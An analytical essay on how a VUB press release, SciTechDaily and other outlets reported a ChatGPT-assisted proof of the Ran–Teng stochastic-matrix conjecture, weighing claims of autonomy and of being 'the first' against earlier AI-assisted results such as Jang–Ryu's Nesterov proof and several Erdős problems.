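Suppose a supervisor gives a doctoral student a theorem to prove and an old paper to read, and the student comes back with a promising argument that contains a false lemma. After several rounds of corrections, the proof is right. The student would deserve a large share of the credit, and people might well praise their independence, but nobody would say they had worked autonomously.

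Later in 2026, other mathematicians used ChatGPT in ways that fit the word much better. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers gave the model open problems in number theory. It substantially improved a known bound in under two hours, and Gowers said his own mathematical contribution was zero. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of an Erdős problem "without other information". According to Spektrum's *KI und Mathematik* (2026), OpenAI had published 372 results by October, each of which an AI agent had obtained from a single prompt.

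Even Price's solution needed experts afterwards. *Creative solution* (2026), from heise online, reports that the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman found the raw output quite poor and that it took a specialist to understand it. So it would be too strict to demand that nobody have to check or tidy up the result. These cases differ from VUB's in how they started, because neither Gowers nor Price told the model how to approach the proof.

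On this evidence, "independently" fits only one stage of the VUB project, the step from the researchers' hints to a plan. Verbeken's own words in the release are more accurate than its title. "I had long suspected that ChatGPT could help me prove unsolved mathematical problems," he says, describing the model as a helper in his own work. He was also surprised "at how efficiently that worked out". That may be so, but the preprint doesn't state the total hours spent.

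In an opinion piece published before the proof, Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, the three researchers quoted in the release, describe a world "where machines surpass us in ever more areas" and ask whether people can find a new intellectual role by collaborating with machines. They were plainly not sceptics about the technology. Still, "collaborating" is a good description of what they went on to do, and VUB could have used the word in the release's title.

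### Did the proof go beyond the training data?

Ginis makes the most ambitious claim in the release. He says people often think that "the creativity of systems is fundamentally limited to reformulations of their training ...", and he is glad that the lab can "dispel that misconception with our work as well".

That depends on what the sceptics believe. Some may think that a language model can only reword what somebody has already written. The VUB proof is good evidence against that. Ran and Teng published their formula in 2024 without a proof, so the identity linking it to the older method can't have been in a paper from 1946. An earlier proof could have gone unnoticed in the training data, but there is no evidence of one.

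Other sceptics accept that models can produce new results but doubt that they can devise new methods. The preprint on the VUB proof, which Ginis co-wrote, supports their view, since it credits the model with adapting a classical template "rather than introducing a fundamentally new method".

The best reply on Ginis's behalf is that adapting a known method to an unsolved case still produces a new theorem. Much published mathematics comes about this way. Verbeken and Ginis also adapted a known method when they later extended the argument to rings of any length, and it would be silly to call their theorem a reformulation. The same standard should apply to a model. This reply seems right about "reformulations", but it gives less support to "creativity", which usually means more than applying a suggested technique well.

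The Erdős problem that Price gave to ChatGPT in April is a stronger example for Ginis's purpose. Nature reported that the solution used a strategy that surprised specialists. The mathematician Terence Tao said it revealed an undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, the kind of random process that 4-cycle matrices also describe. The Decoder reported that Kevin Barreto, who was about to join OpenAI, called the technique a creative step that people had overlooked for years. However, ten leading mathematicians had already tested the creativity of AI systems, and heise online calls their results disappointing. Ginis may well have been right about what language models can do, but the Ran–Teng proof was weak evidence for it.

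Ann Dooms, a professor of mathematics at the same university, distinguishes people from models differently. In an article on VUB's website, she says AI "can combine existing knowledge and generate proofs at remarkable speed", whereas people ask new questions, develop new structures and understand why a proof works. The Ran–Teng case fits her description quite well, since two mathematicians asked the question and the model combined existing knowledge into most of an answer.

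### Algaba on checking

VUB also misdescribes the preprint's subject. It says the "key question" is whether vibe-proving will develop over the coming year as quickly as vibe-coding, in which programmers tell a model in ordinary language what a program should do. Verbeken and colleagues ask the more modest question of whether individual researchers can make real mathematical progress with consumer models if people check the results.

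They compare vibe-coding with vibe-proving mainly to point out a difference. A programmer can test code by running it, but someone has to check every step of a proof written in ordinary prose, because a single hidden gap can invalidate the whole argument. Rapid progress in vibe-coding is therefore a poor guide to how fast vibe-proving will improve.

Algaba returns to this difficulty in the release's last quotation. He says that candidate proofs can now come much faster, but "the bottleneck then becomes human verification". This matches the preprint, but he goes beyond it when he adds that language models "will help us there too".

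The team's experience only moderately supported this prediction. ChatGPT was useful as a referee while the drafts had large gaps. After the researchers closed those gaps, further requests for a "hypercritical" review produced mostly comments on style and an occasional false alarm. For checking the long algebra, they recommend using programs instead.

Algaba's prediction has nevertheless held up well, because language models and checking programs turned out to work together. WATTBA's *AI van Google DeepMind zet bijna 28.000 wiskundepapers om in bewijzen* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind used AI to translate nearly 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean, so that a computer can check each step. Researchers still have to check whether every translation means exactly what the authors meant. That would be a small job for the Ran–Teng theorem, because a specialist would only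 have to compare one matrix and three inequalities with their Lean versions and could leave Lemma 4 to the computer.

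## SciTechDaily and other science and news sites

SciTechDaily rewrote the press release almost sentence by sentence and gave it a new headline. The text still describes the VUB lab as "one of the first" to get original proofs from a commercially available model, but the headline uses "for the first time" and calls the conjecture a geometry problem. Neither expression comes from VUB. A French-language site, a Jordanian site and an Indian site later published shorter versions, often with wording closer to SciTechDaily's than to VUB's.

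### The text, paragraph by paragraph

SciTechDaily's text has eight paragraphs, like the release, and covers the same points in the same order.

| Paragraph | VUB | SciTechDaily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ChatGPT "could independently solve a mathematical problem" | ChatGPT "was able to solve a mathematical problem on its own" |
| 2 | People believe a conjecture because of "many examples or indications" | They believe it because of "patterns or repeated results" |
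| 3 | ChatGPT was "particularly useful in the search for the proof" | ChatGPT "played a key role in exploring possible approaches" |
| 4 | ChatGPT worked with "minimal human intervention" | ChatGPT worked with "limited human input" |
| 5 | Verbeken's remark about his surprise | The same words |
| 6 | Models "explore and structure high-level theoretical reasoning" | Models "organize and explore complex theoretical ideas" |
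| 7 | People are "still crucial" | Human involvement "remains essential" |
| 8 | "An important moment", given "human supervision and critical reasoning" | "A significant step", given "careful human oversight" |

Some of SciTechDaily's changes improve on VUB's wording. It corrected "structure of the evidence" to the proof's structure and replaced "minimal" with "limited", which is closer to the preprint. VUB had wrongly called the comparison with vibe-coding the preprint's "key question", while SciTechDaily writes only that the researchers "also raise the question".

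The first paragraph got worse. "On its own" is plainer than "independently," but it suggests more strongly that no one else was involved. "Independently" can at a stretch describe a student working through an assignment someone else set.

SciTechDaily also made a mistake of its own by calling vibe-proving "a new AI reasoning method" in the two-sentence summary above the text. Verbeken and colleagues use the word for a way for a person and a model to work together. Anyone who read only the summary would probably imagine a new technique inside ChatGPT.

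SciTechDaily kept nearly all of the press release's content, including the seven chat sessions, the four versions of the proof, the human checking and the remarks by Ginis and Algaba. The article's serious omissions were already in the release. It never states the conjecture and doesn't mention that the drafts contained errors, although Verbeken and colleagues call one early gap "fatal". It also leaves out the lost sessions with ChatGPT-5.1. Of the four limitations that the researchers list, it reports only the slowness of checking, in Algaba's closing remark. No mathematician from outside the team comments on the result.

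SciTechDaily could easily have filled the first of these gaps. Its article ends with a full reference to the preprint, including the date and all five authors. VUB had supplied the title and identifier but not the date, and had named only three authors, so somebody at SciTechDaily must have looked the preprint up. The abstract specifies the subject, a family of "row-stochastic" matrices. The term is difficult for a general reader, but including it would have been a start. The abstract doesn't mention ChatGPT-5.1 or the false claim in Lemma 2, so a writer who read no further would not have known about them.

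The reference at least gives Vagenende and Guerry, two of the proof's three reviewers, the credit that VUB had not.

### From "one of the first" to "for the first time"

The headline changes only a few words, but without "one of" it no longer leaves room for earlier results. Most readers will take it to mean that AI had done something it had never done before. It could also mean only that this conjecture had been proved for the first time, but that is true of any newly proved conjecture and would not be worth putting in a headline.

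SciTechDaily put the quotation that corrects its headline in the fourth paragraph, below the first subheading. VUB had done the same in its press release, putting the strongest claim in the title and the qualification further down.

"Geometry" is harder to explain, since the word appears in neither the release nor SciTechDaily's own text. It may come from the preprint, where Verbeken and colleagues call Dmitriev and Dynkin's 1946 approach "a geometric method" and, in the introduction, mention AI results in Olympiad geometry and arithmetic geometry. Or a headline writer may have seen "spectral region" in the preprint's title and thought of shapes. If the word did come from the passage about the 1946 method, the writer may not have read on to the next subsection, where Verbeken and colleagues state the conjecture.

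Like SciTechDaily, NixAPI's *ChatGPT-5.2 Achieves Mathematical Proof Breakthrough* (2026) drops "one of". The post, dated 23 March, is from the sales blog of a company that resells access to language models. It has "for the First Time" in a heading and, a few lines below, a quotation in which the researchers call themselves "among the first". It also places the paper "on the arXiv preprint server", a phrase found in Steenhoudt's version for Phys.org but not in VUB's release or SciTechDaily's article. NixAPI therefore probably worked from Phys.org and made the same change separately. The change is easy to make because headlines have little space and "one of the first" sounds less newsworthy.

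### Three shorter versions

Adrien writes in *A first*, on the French-language site Techno-Science.net, that ChatGPT "autonomously solved" the problem. Roya News and The Mainstream both use "independently" instead. The three versions differ more in which details they kept than in this wording.

| Detail | SciTechDaily | Adrien | Roya News | The Mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chat sessions | yes | "several" | yes | yes |
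| Four versions of the proof | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Checking by people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "One of the first" | in the text | no | no | no |
| A stronger claim to be first | in the headline | in the headline | in the text | no |
| "Geometry" | in the headline | no | in the headline and text | in the headline and text |
| Ginis on creativity | quoted | paraphrased | no | paraphrased |

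Like SciTechDaily, they all omit the statement of the conjecture, the errors in this proof, the ChatGPT-5.1 sessions, the researchers' other three limitations and any outside opinion.

Adrien's headline begins with "A first", but Adrien doesn't explain what was first. SciTechDaily at least included the researchers' more modest sentence. Adrien left it out, so nothing in the article qualifies the headline.

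Adrien fills the space with two general explanations, one of conjectures and one of language models. Adrien writes that proving a conjecture can take centuries and is "always a landmark event in the discipline", which makes a two-year-old question with a small readership sound famous. The explanation of language models is better. Adrien warns that they can produce plausible arguments with "logical errors or unjustified leaps", which is a fair description of the early drafts, but doesn't connect the warning to the VUB proof. Of the four articles, Adrien's comes closest to reporting an actual mistake, with the remark that people had to resolve "the last inaccuracies". The other three mention only gaps.

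SciTechDaily exaggerated in its headline, which readers could recognize as the site's own wording. Roya News repeated the claim to be first in the text of its article and attributed it to the VUB team. It wrote that, "according to the researchers", the proof is "the first evidence" that a commercial model can independently produce original proofs. The researchers had claimed only to be among the first, but a reader of Roya News would conclude that they had claimed priority.

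Roya News also altered the quotations. In the release, Verbeken says he had long suspected that ChatGPT "could help me prove unsolved mathematical problems". Roya News quotes him as believing that it "could assist in solving unresolved mathematical problems", which drops the reference to help with his own work. It also changed Algaba's hope that models "will help us there too" into a prediction that they will "continue to streamline the process".

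The most likely explanation is that the story was translated from English into Arabic for the Jordanian audience and then back into English, which would also explain several other oddities. Roya News writes that the conjecture was not "officially" proven, where SciTechDaily has "formally", and the Arabic word *rasmi* can mean either. Teng became "Ting", an easy mistake because Arabic has no separate letter for a short e. The Dutch-speaking VUB became the "Free University of Brussels", a literal translation that also fits the city's French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles. No Arabic version has turned up to confirm this.

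The Mainstream is the most restrained about novelty. It calls the study a breakthrough but does not call it a first, and its picture caption says that ChatGPT "helps prove" the conjecture, which is more accurate than the title of the university's release.

The Mainstream's paraphrases are less careful. VUB and SciTechDaily both leave open whether vibe-proving will develop as quickly as vibe-coding, but The Mainstream reports that researchers "believe a similar trajectory could unfold". It also says Ginis argued against the idea that AI can "only recombine existing knowledge", whereas he had spoken of "reformulations of their training data". That is a stronger claim than he made, and it contradicts his own preprint, in which Verbeken and colleagues credit the model with "assembling and adapting" a classical template, which is a way of recombining existing knowledge.

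### Who drew on whom

All four articles are based on the release, directly or indirectly, so the facts they share can't show whether one copied another. The useful evidence is wording that appears in two articles but not in the release.

The clearest example is "organize and explore complex theoretical ideas", which SciTechDaily substituted for VUB's stiffer phrase about theoretical reasoning. Adrien and Roya News use the same six words, and The Mainstream has "organise and test complex theoretical ideas". Adrien also shares SciTechDaily's statement that commercial language models "can produce original mathematical proofs". Roya News shares "exploring possible approaches" and "careful human oversight", The Mainstream shares "limited human input", and both use "geometry". These overlaps make it very likely that all three worked from SciTechDaily's article or something based on it.

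This is an inference, and it is stronger for Roya News than for the other two. Roya News repeats several of SciTechDaily's phrases as well as its mistaken reference to geometry. However, its phrase "minimal human assistance" is closer to VUB's "minimal human intervention", though a translator could easily have chosen the same adjective. Adrien never mentions geometry, perhaps because he noticed that the word was wrong or had no use for it.

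Adrien names only arXiv, the server that hosts the preprint, as a source. He must also have used another source, because he paraphrases Verbeken's surprise and Ginis's remark on creativity, which are in the release and in SciTechDaily's article but not in the preprint.

Neither SciTechDaily's article nor The Mainstream's has a reliable date. Techno-Science.net numbers its articles, and *A first* has a lower number than Adrien's *Une IA d'OpenAI résout une énigme mathématique vieille de 80 ans* (2026), which is dated 12 June. So *A first* probably appeared before then, but it could have been at any time in a period of almost three months.

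The quotations are better evidence of which text drew on which. SciTechDaily reproduces all three researchers' remarks in VUB's exact words. Roya News alters the two it includes, and Adrien and The Mainstream only paraphrase. SciTechDaily could not have reconstructed the original wording from any of these, so it must have used the release or a faithful copy of it.

Roya News and The Mainstream may also have shared an intermediate source that has not been found. Both write of "speed and efficiency" where Verbeken had said only "how efficiently", and both give ChatGPT a "central role" where SciTechDaily has a "key" one. Neither can have relied on the other alone, because The Mainstream spells Teng correctly and includes Ginis, while Roya News has phrases from SciTechDaily that The Mainstream lacks. But "speed and efficiency" and "central role" are stock phrases that two writers could have chosen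 independently. Writers who used the same paraphrasing software on the same release might also produce similar sentences, although that would not explain why two of them called the problem geometry.

Comparing the texts shows what an article copied, dropped or added, but not why, or what readers believed after reading it. SciTechDaily may have written "for the first time" to attract readers, someone may have misread "one of the first", or an editor who had never seen the quotation may have written the headline.

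### What SciTechDaily's readers objected to

On that last point, the comments under SciTechDaily's article offer some anecdotal evidence. There are fewer than twenty comments, and several are about *Star Trek*, the digits of pi or climate change. Commenters are a small, self-selected group and can't represent the readership as a whole, but some of them read the article more critically than its headline writer did.

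One reader quotes the sentence about seven sessions and four versions and asks, "How is that 'solving on its own' lol". The preprint supports this reader's doubt, mainly because the researchers supplied the theorem and the method. The number of sessions is weaker evidence, since a mathematician working alone might also need seven, but it was the best evidence SciTechDaily's readers had because they didn't know what the researchers had supplied.

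One reader replied that without ChatGPT the proof "wouldn't have happened", and that people were refusing to accept the truth. Another said the researchers "could have done it without the help of an LLM". The preprint supports neither claim, because the team did not try to prove the conjecture without the model. The second reader also thought that ChatGPT had rebuilt a proof from mathematics in its training data. That is partly right, since the strategy was classical, but the researchers had pointed the model to it themselves.

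In one of the plainest comments, and the one closest to the preprint, the writer says that ChatGPT did not solve the conjecture independently but "played a major assisting role". That is still more credit than the team gave the model in May.

A longer comment compares the researchers' prompts to a scene in Plato, the one in the *Meno* where Socrates questions an unschooled enslaved boy until he works out how to double the area of a square. The reader argues that the right leading questions can bring anyone, a naive child or an AI, to the desired conclusion. The comparison is a good one, and the reader made it without knowing how much the first prompts had contained. It fails in one respect, because Socrates already knew the solution, while the VUB researchers had a theorem they believed and a method they hoped would work, but no proof. Their questions could steer ChatGPT towards the 1946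 method but could not lead it step by step through an argument nobody had yet found.

Another reader wonders whether ChatGPT had merely convinced the researchers through "overly affirmative responses". This is a sensible worry about any long conversation with a chatbot, especially when all the named reviewers belong to the team. The team's own checking and its reviews in fresh sessions offered some protection. The theorem is correct, so ChatGPT had not convinced them of a false result. The SciTechDaily article mentions human checking but does not describe it, so readers could not learn about these precautions from it.

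Readers can confirm the last complaint from the article alone. Its writer points out that the article discusses a proof at length without giving "any information at all about what this mathematical proof actually was". The commenter just above had protested that SciTechDaily made it sound as if ChatGPT had found "the first odd perfect number", the subject of one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Had the article stated the conjecture, readers would not have expected a result on that scale.

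## ZDNet Korea and the reports from Turkey, Russia, the Czech Republic, Poland and Spain

Searches in Korean, Turkish, Russian, Czech, Polish and Spanish did not find the ZDNet Korea report or any report on the VUB proof in the other five languages. They returned mostly English pages and articles about other AI proofs. The searches were brief, with only one each in Czech, Polish and Spanish, so the reports may well exist. But neither the coverage in these countries nor the dates given earlier (February for ZDNet Korea and March to July for the rest) have been confirmed.

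It is therefore unknown whether any of these outlets called the proof a first, credited ChatGPT alone, mentioned human checking, explained the conjecture or asked an outside mathematician about it. It is also unknown whether any of them mentioned the finished proof after VUB's mathematicians posted it on 7 May.

### What a reporter could have read in February

If ZDNet Korea did cover the proof in February, it did so within a week of the preprint's submission at 17:52 UTC on Saturday 21 February, which was early Sunday morning in Seoul. The preprint is the obvious source for a report that early, but a journalist could also have found the result in someone else's summary, and only the article itself could show which.

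The preprint's abstract would have been a better source for reporters than the press release in some ways. In it, Verbeken and colleagues give the conjecture's number and specify that the model came with a consumer subscription. They also include the caveat about human experts, and they don't use the release's "autonomously" or "one of the first", so a reporter with only the abstract would have had less encouragement to exaggerate.

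The authors filed the preprint under artificial intelligence and machine learning, with no mathematics category. Technology reporters who follow new AI papers could easily have seen it, but specialists in matrices, who could have told them how narrow the question was, were less likely to.

### A Spanish version from a French site

The best lead found for a Spanish report is Adrien's page at Techno-Science.net, which lists versions of the article in French, German, Spanish and Portuguese. The Spanish version has not turned up, and it would be weak evidence of coverage in Spain because Techno-Science.net is a French-language site that publishes the same article in several languages. Counting countries by the language of the articles could make one writer's work look like coverage in several countries.

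### Unproven, unsolvable and independent

Translators could easily turn "unproven" into "unsolvable". In Russian, *nedokazannaya* means "unproven" and *nedokazuyemaya* means "unprovable". Similarly, in Czech, *nevyřešený* means "unsolved" and *neřešitelný* means "unsolvable". Mathematicians call a statement unprovable when no proof of it can exist within a given set of axioms, so a headline announcing a proof of an unprovable conjecture would contradict itself.

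Readers can make the same change without any translation. SciTechDaily's headline, *For the First Time ChatGPT Has Solved an Unproven Math Problem*, correctly uses "unproven", but one commenter complained that the article made it sound as if ChatGPT had solved "a previously 'unsolvable' problem".

Roya News, the Jordanian outlet whose English article may be a translation from Arabic, made a different change, writing in its summary that ChatGPT "developed an independent proof for a challenging geometry problem". In VUB's release, "independently" describes how the model worked. Mathematicians usually call a proof independent when its author did not rely on an existing proof of the same theorem, so the new phrase could suggest that somebody had already proved the conjecture. The article's next paragraph rules that out by saying the problem had never been solved before. Roya News also added the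 word "challenging"; neither VUB nor SciTechDaily says how hard the problem was.

If any of the missing reports turn up, the names and facts in them will be more useful than the phrasing for tracing their sources, because a translator may change every distinctive expression. Remarks by Verbeken, Ginis or Algaba would point to the release or something based on it. The conjecture's number would suggest that the writer had looked at the preprint, because VUB and SciTechDaily both omit the number. If the article called the conjecture a geometry problem, the writer probably drew on SciTechDaily, directly or through another site.

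## Was it the first time, and was it geometry?

It was not the first time. In October 2025, four months before the VUB preprint, two mathematicians in Los Angeles used ChatGPT to answer an open question that one of them had tried and failed to answer. In January 2026, ChatGPT solved a problem that goes back to Paul Erdős, with much less help than it had from the VUB team. SciTechDaily's "for the first time" is defensible only with conditions missing from the headline, such as the type of ChatGPT subscription used. "Geometry" is easier to defend, although the VUB team classified its theorem under a different subject.

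### An open question in optimisation

The October result concerns a method for finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The basic method, gradient descent, steps repeatedly downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov added momentum, which makes it much faster. After k steps, the remaining height above the minimum is at most a constant divided by k², instead of a constant divided by k. But a bowl can have a flat bottom with many lowest points, so this bound on the height doesn't establish whether the steps settle at one point or drift across the bottom forever. Jang and Ryu (2025) proved in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* that the steps always settle at a single point.

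Their argument is short. They first replace the steps with a continuous motion X(t) over the function f, whose lowest value is f*. For any lowest point z, they use the energy

E(z) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tẊ + 2(X − z)‖²,

where Ẋ is the velocity and the double bars mean length. Earlier researchers had shown that this energy never increases, so it levels off in the long run. Now suppose the motion keeps coming back to two different lowest points, z₁ and z₂. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels the terms for height and speed and leaves

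t·h′ + 2h = E(z₁) − E(z₂).

Here h is the squared distance from X to z₁ minus the squared distance from X to z₂, and h′ is its rate of change. The right-hand side levels off, so h must level off too. But if z₁ and z₂ are a distance d apart, h is close to −d² whenever the motion is near z₁ and close to d² whenever it is near z₂. A quantity that levels off can't keep returning to two different values, so d must be 0 and the two points are the same. A similar argument works for Nesterov's separate steps.

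Ryu and several other researchers had missed the subtraction in earlier attempts. It came out of long conversations with GPT-5 Pro, in which about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. Jang and Ryu threw those out, kept a consistent set of facts and decided when to abandon an approach. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), the work took about twelve hours over three days. Ryu also had the model check results in fresh chats, as the VUB team later did.

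OpenAI gives its model less credit than the mathematicians do. It writes that GPT-5 suggested several key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof. Jang and Ryu write that ChatGPT did "ultimately produce the final proof argument". They add that a single prompt, which James R. Lee sent them after the announcement, is enough to get a proof for the continuous motion. On their third try, the prompt produced what they call a correct proof, and they print the chat.

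The printed chat isn't quite that good. It contains the crucial subtraction, but GPT-5 Pro starts from a different energy, which includes a running total with a minus sign. That total might grow without limit, yet the model assumes that the energy has a lower limit. It then concludes that a second total is finite, although Jang and Ryu say earlier in the paper that existing techniques can't prove this and it may be false. Their own proof avoids the problem by using the standard energy, so the theorem stands, but an expert would still have to repair the one-prompt version.

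Jang and Ryu had already withdrawn a side result about motions with less friction because it rested on an argument from the model that they hadn't checked carefully. The main theorem has better support. By 24 October a second team had its own proof for Nesterov's separate steps, building only on Jang and Ryu's 21 October post announcing the continuous case. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, a benchmark study from December 2025, also describes the problem as open until Jang and Ryu resolved it. However, it calls the continuous-time proof "known", and so leaves out the stage at which ChatGPT had helped most.

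Read plainly, SciTechDaily's headline is wrong, because this result shows that ChatGPT had already solved an open problem. It is also a more impressive example than the VUB proof, because specialists had tried the problem and did not already have the decisive idea. OpenAI's description of the problem as "40-year-old" is generous. Nesterov's method is that old, but the earliest of the four works that Jang and Ryu cite for the question being open dates from 2011. They write that the work attracted attention as "one of the earliest instances" of its kind, which is about as careful as VUB's "one of the first".

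### When "open" doesn't mean unsolved

Jang and Ryu made their announcement at an awkward moment, the day after Fortune reported on a much bigger claim that OpenAI staff had just retracted (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published papers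 he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

Weil and SciTechDaily each made a careful phrase more exciting by dropping the words that made it true. The Decoder also changed the wording of Bloom's correction, quoting him as complaining of a "misinterpretation".

The episode also shows that checking whether a proof is correct doesn't establish whether it is new. GPT-5 had done something useful, and nobody complained that the solutions were wrong, but the claim that they were new was false.

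It happened again at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had been trying Erdős problems on language models with Liam Price, the amateur who would solve a better-known one in April. Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first proof that a language model had found fully autonomously and that no person had found before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within a few hours that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

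Such rediscoveries were common. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to go through 700 conjectures marked open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. In early 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October, mostly by searching the literature.

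But some of the 2025 results were new. One is in *Problem 848*, a short paper about sets of whole numbers in which the product of any two members, plus 1, is divisible by a square larger than 1. Numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 is 50, a multiple of 25. ChatGPT 5 Pro suggested the main additional lemma. It then tried to finish the proof in "various elaborate and incorrect ways", and those failures led the mathematicians to a step that worked.

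### Three Erdős problems in January 2026

By 4 January, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao, who follows AI work on these problems closely, wrote that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Price and Barreto had learned that the model gave up too easily when a problem appeared to be open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. This wording helped the model without giving it any mathematics, whereas the VUB team gave ChatGPT a theorem and a method.

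The checking was also stricter than VUB's. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, another AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean for a computer to check and fixed some minor errors in the process.

Tao cautioned that mathematicians already had similar results with similar proofs, and that Erdős had misstated the original problem. Just a few months earlier, users of Bloom's site had worked out what Erdős probably meant, which helps explain why nobody had written about it. The solvable version of Problem 728 was therefore even newer than the Ran–Teng conjecture.

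Problem 397 followed a few days later. It is about the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle (2, 6, 20, 70, 252, 924 and so on). The question is whether a product of some of them can equal a product of others in infinitely many ways. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* reports that Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle translated the answer into Lean, and Tao accepted it. Solutions are easy to check. For example, 6 × 924 is 3.96 times 20 × 70, and the middle number of row 100 is 3.96 times the middle number of row 98, so 6 × 924 times the middle number of row 98 equals 20 × 70 times the middle number of row 100. Many mathematicians would call the problem a nice exercise, but it had still been listed as open until then.

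Problem 281, also Somani's, looked like the best case. It concerns infinite lists of whole numbers. For each number n on a list, one chooses a remainder and crosses out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by n. With some lists, almost nothing survives, whichever remainders one chooses. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether every such list has a finite opening part that already leaves less than, say, 1% of whole numbers, again whatever the remainders. GPT-5.2 Pro proved that it does. In The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao calls this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

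Soon afterwards, a user of Bloom's site noticed that two old theorems already gave the answer. Rogers had proved that, for a finite list, choosing remainder 0 every time leaves the most numbers not crossed out. With the list 2, 4, for instance, crossing out the multiples of 2 and of 4 leaves half of all numbers, but crossing out the multiples of 2 and the numbers with remainder 1 when divided by 4 leaves only a quarter. So only the case of remainder 0 remained, and Harold Davenport and Erdős had dealt with that in 1936.

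So Problem 281 was neither quite unsolved nor quite solved. The result follows from two older theorems, but nobody seems to have combined them, so a search for the statement itself would have found nothing. Erdős had co-written one of the theorems and apparently didn't know the other, which is so obscure that it may not be available online. Tao moved the problem to a different section of his list of AI results, but noted that the model's proof was still rather different from the older one. GPT-5.2 Pro's new proof is a real achievement, but it is a poor basis for a claim to be first, because experts could have deduced the result in 1980.

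The same could happen to the Ran–Teng conjecture, but it is less likely, because Ran and Teng posed their question recently, in a paper on exactly this subject, and the VUB mathematicians knew the older literature well.

### Four meanings of "first"

| What "first" could mean | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First open problem solved with any ChatGPT model | Refuted | Jang and Ryu, October 2025 |
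| First solved with little human help | Refuted | Problem 728, January 2026 |
| First solved on an ordinary subscription | Open | The earlier cases used Pro models |
| First with published chat transcripts | Refuted, except for a record as full as VUB's | *Problem 848*, 2025 |

Even if nobody had solved Problem 728, the VUB proof would not count as one produced with little human help, because the researchers supplied so much at the start.

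The claim about the subscription is harder to judge. Jang and Ryu used GPT-5 Pro, and Barreto, Price and Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro, both versions of ChatGPT that individuals could pay for. If "ordinary" covers anything on sale to the public, these cases refute the claim. But the Pro models required a more expensive plan than the Thinking model that the VUB team used. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* mentions that Barreto and Price began with the free version of ChatGPT, and that an AI researcher later gave each of them a Pro subscription. No case has turned up of somebody proving something new on a cheaper plan before February 2026, so VUB may have been first in this narrow sense. But nobody has shown that it was, and somebody may have done so earlier without mentioning their plan.

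*Problem 848* links to the main conversation with ChatGPT. Jang and Ryu also published a chat, but it is a weaker precedent for publishing transcripts because it comes from a later one-prompt experiment and not from the original discovery, which they describe as "very nonlinear, interactive, and messy". Although the first chats are lost, Verbeken and colleagues offer a fuller record than either, and no earlier ChatGPT proof with a comparable record has turned up.

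The preprint's introduction should have discouraged anyone from writing "for the first time". Verbeken and colleagues cite the DeepMind paper on the 700 conjectures three times there, once as an example of AI applied to open problems at scale. They say they add an account at "subscription-level" that outsiders can audit.

The preprint's introduction credits the Erdős results to "specialized" systems and treats as unresolved whether individual researchers could make real progress with consumer models. By then Jang and Ryu had done so with a very similar routine of generating, discarding and rechecking, and Barreto and Price had done so with less mathematical training. The preprint's 72 references omit both Jang and Ryu's paper and the January proofs by GPT-5.2 Pro. "Early evidence" is still a fair title, but a journalist who relied on the introduction would have learned only that AI had solved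 open problems before, not that ChatGPT had.

### Is it a geometry problem?

Mathematicians would not classify the proof as geometry. Vagenende and colleagues posted the finished proof under spectral theory, the study of eigenvalues. They gave it two codes from the standard subject classification, 15A18 for eigenvalues and 15B51 for stochastic matrices, whereas the main geometry codes start with 51, 52 and 53. All four of their keywords concern matrices or eigenvalues, and Ran and Teng published the conjecture in a linear algebra journal.

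The label is still defensible. The answer is a shape, which the mathematics paper illustrates. The proof depends on angles, and the VUB team itself calls the 1946 method behind it geometric.

One can even restate the Ran–Teng problem in school geometry, without matrices. A line segment of length 1 runs from O to E, and P is a point above it. One chooses four points on the segment, with repeats allowed but none at E, and measures the angle at each between the direction of E and the direction of P. For which P can one choose the four points so that the angles add up to 360 degrees and the four distances to P have the same product as the four distances to E? If P is half a unit above the middle of the segment, choosing the midpoint four times works, because every angle is 90 degrees and every distance is ½. If P is half a unit above O, no choice works. The points P that work are exactly the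 nonreal eigenvalues in the upper half of the region.

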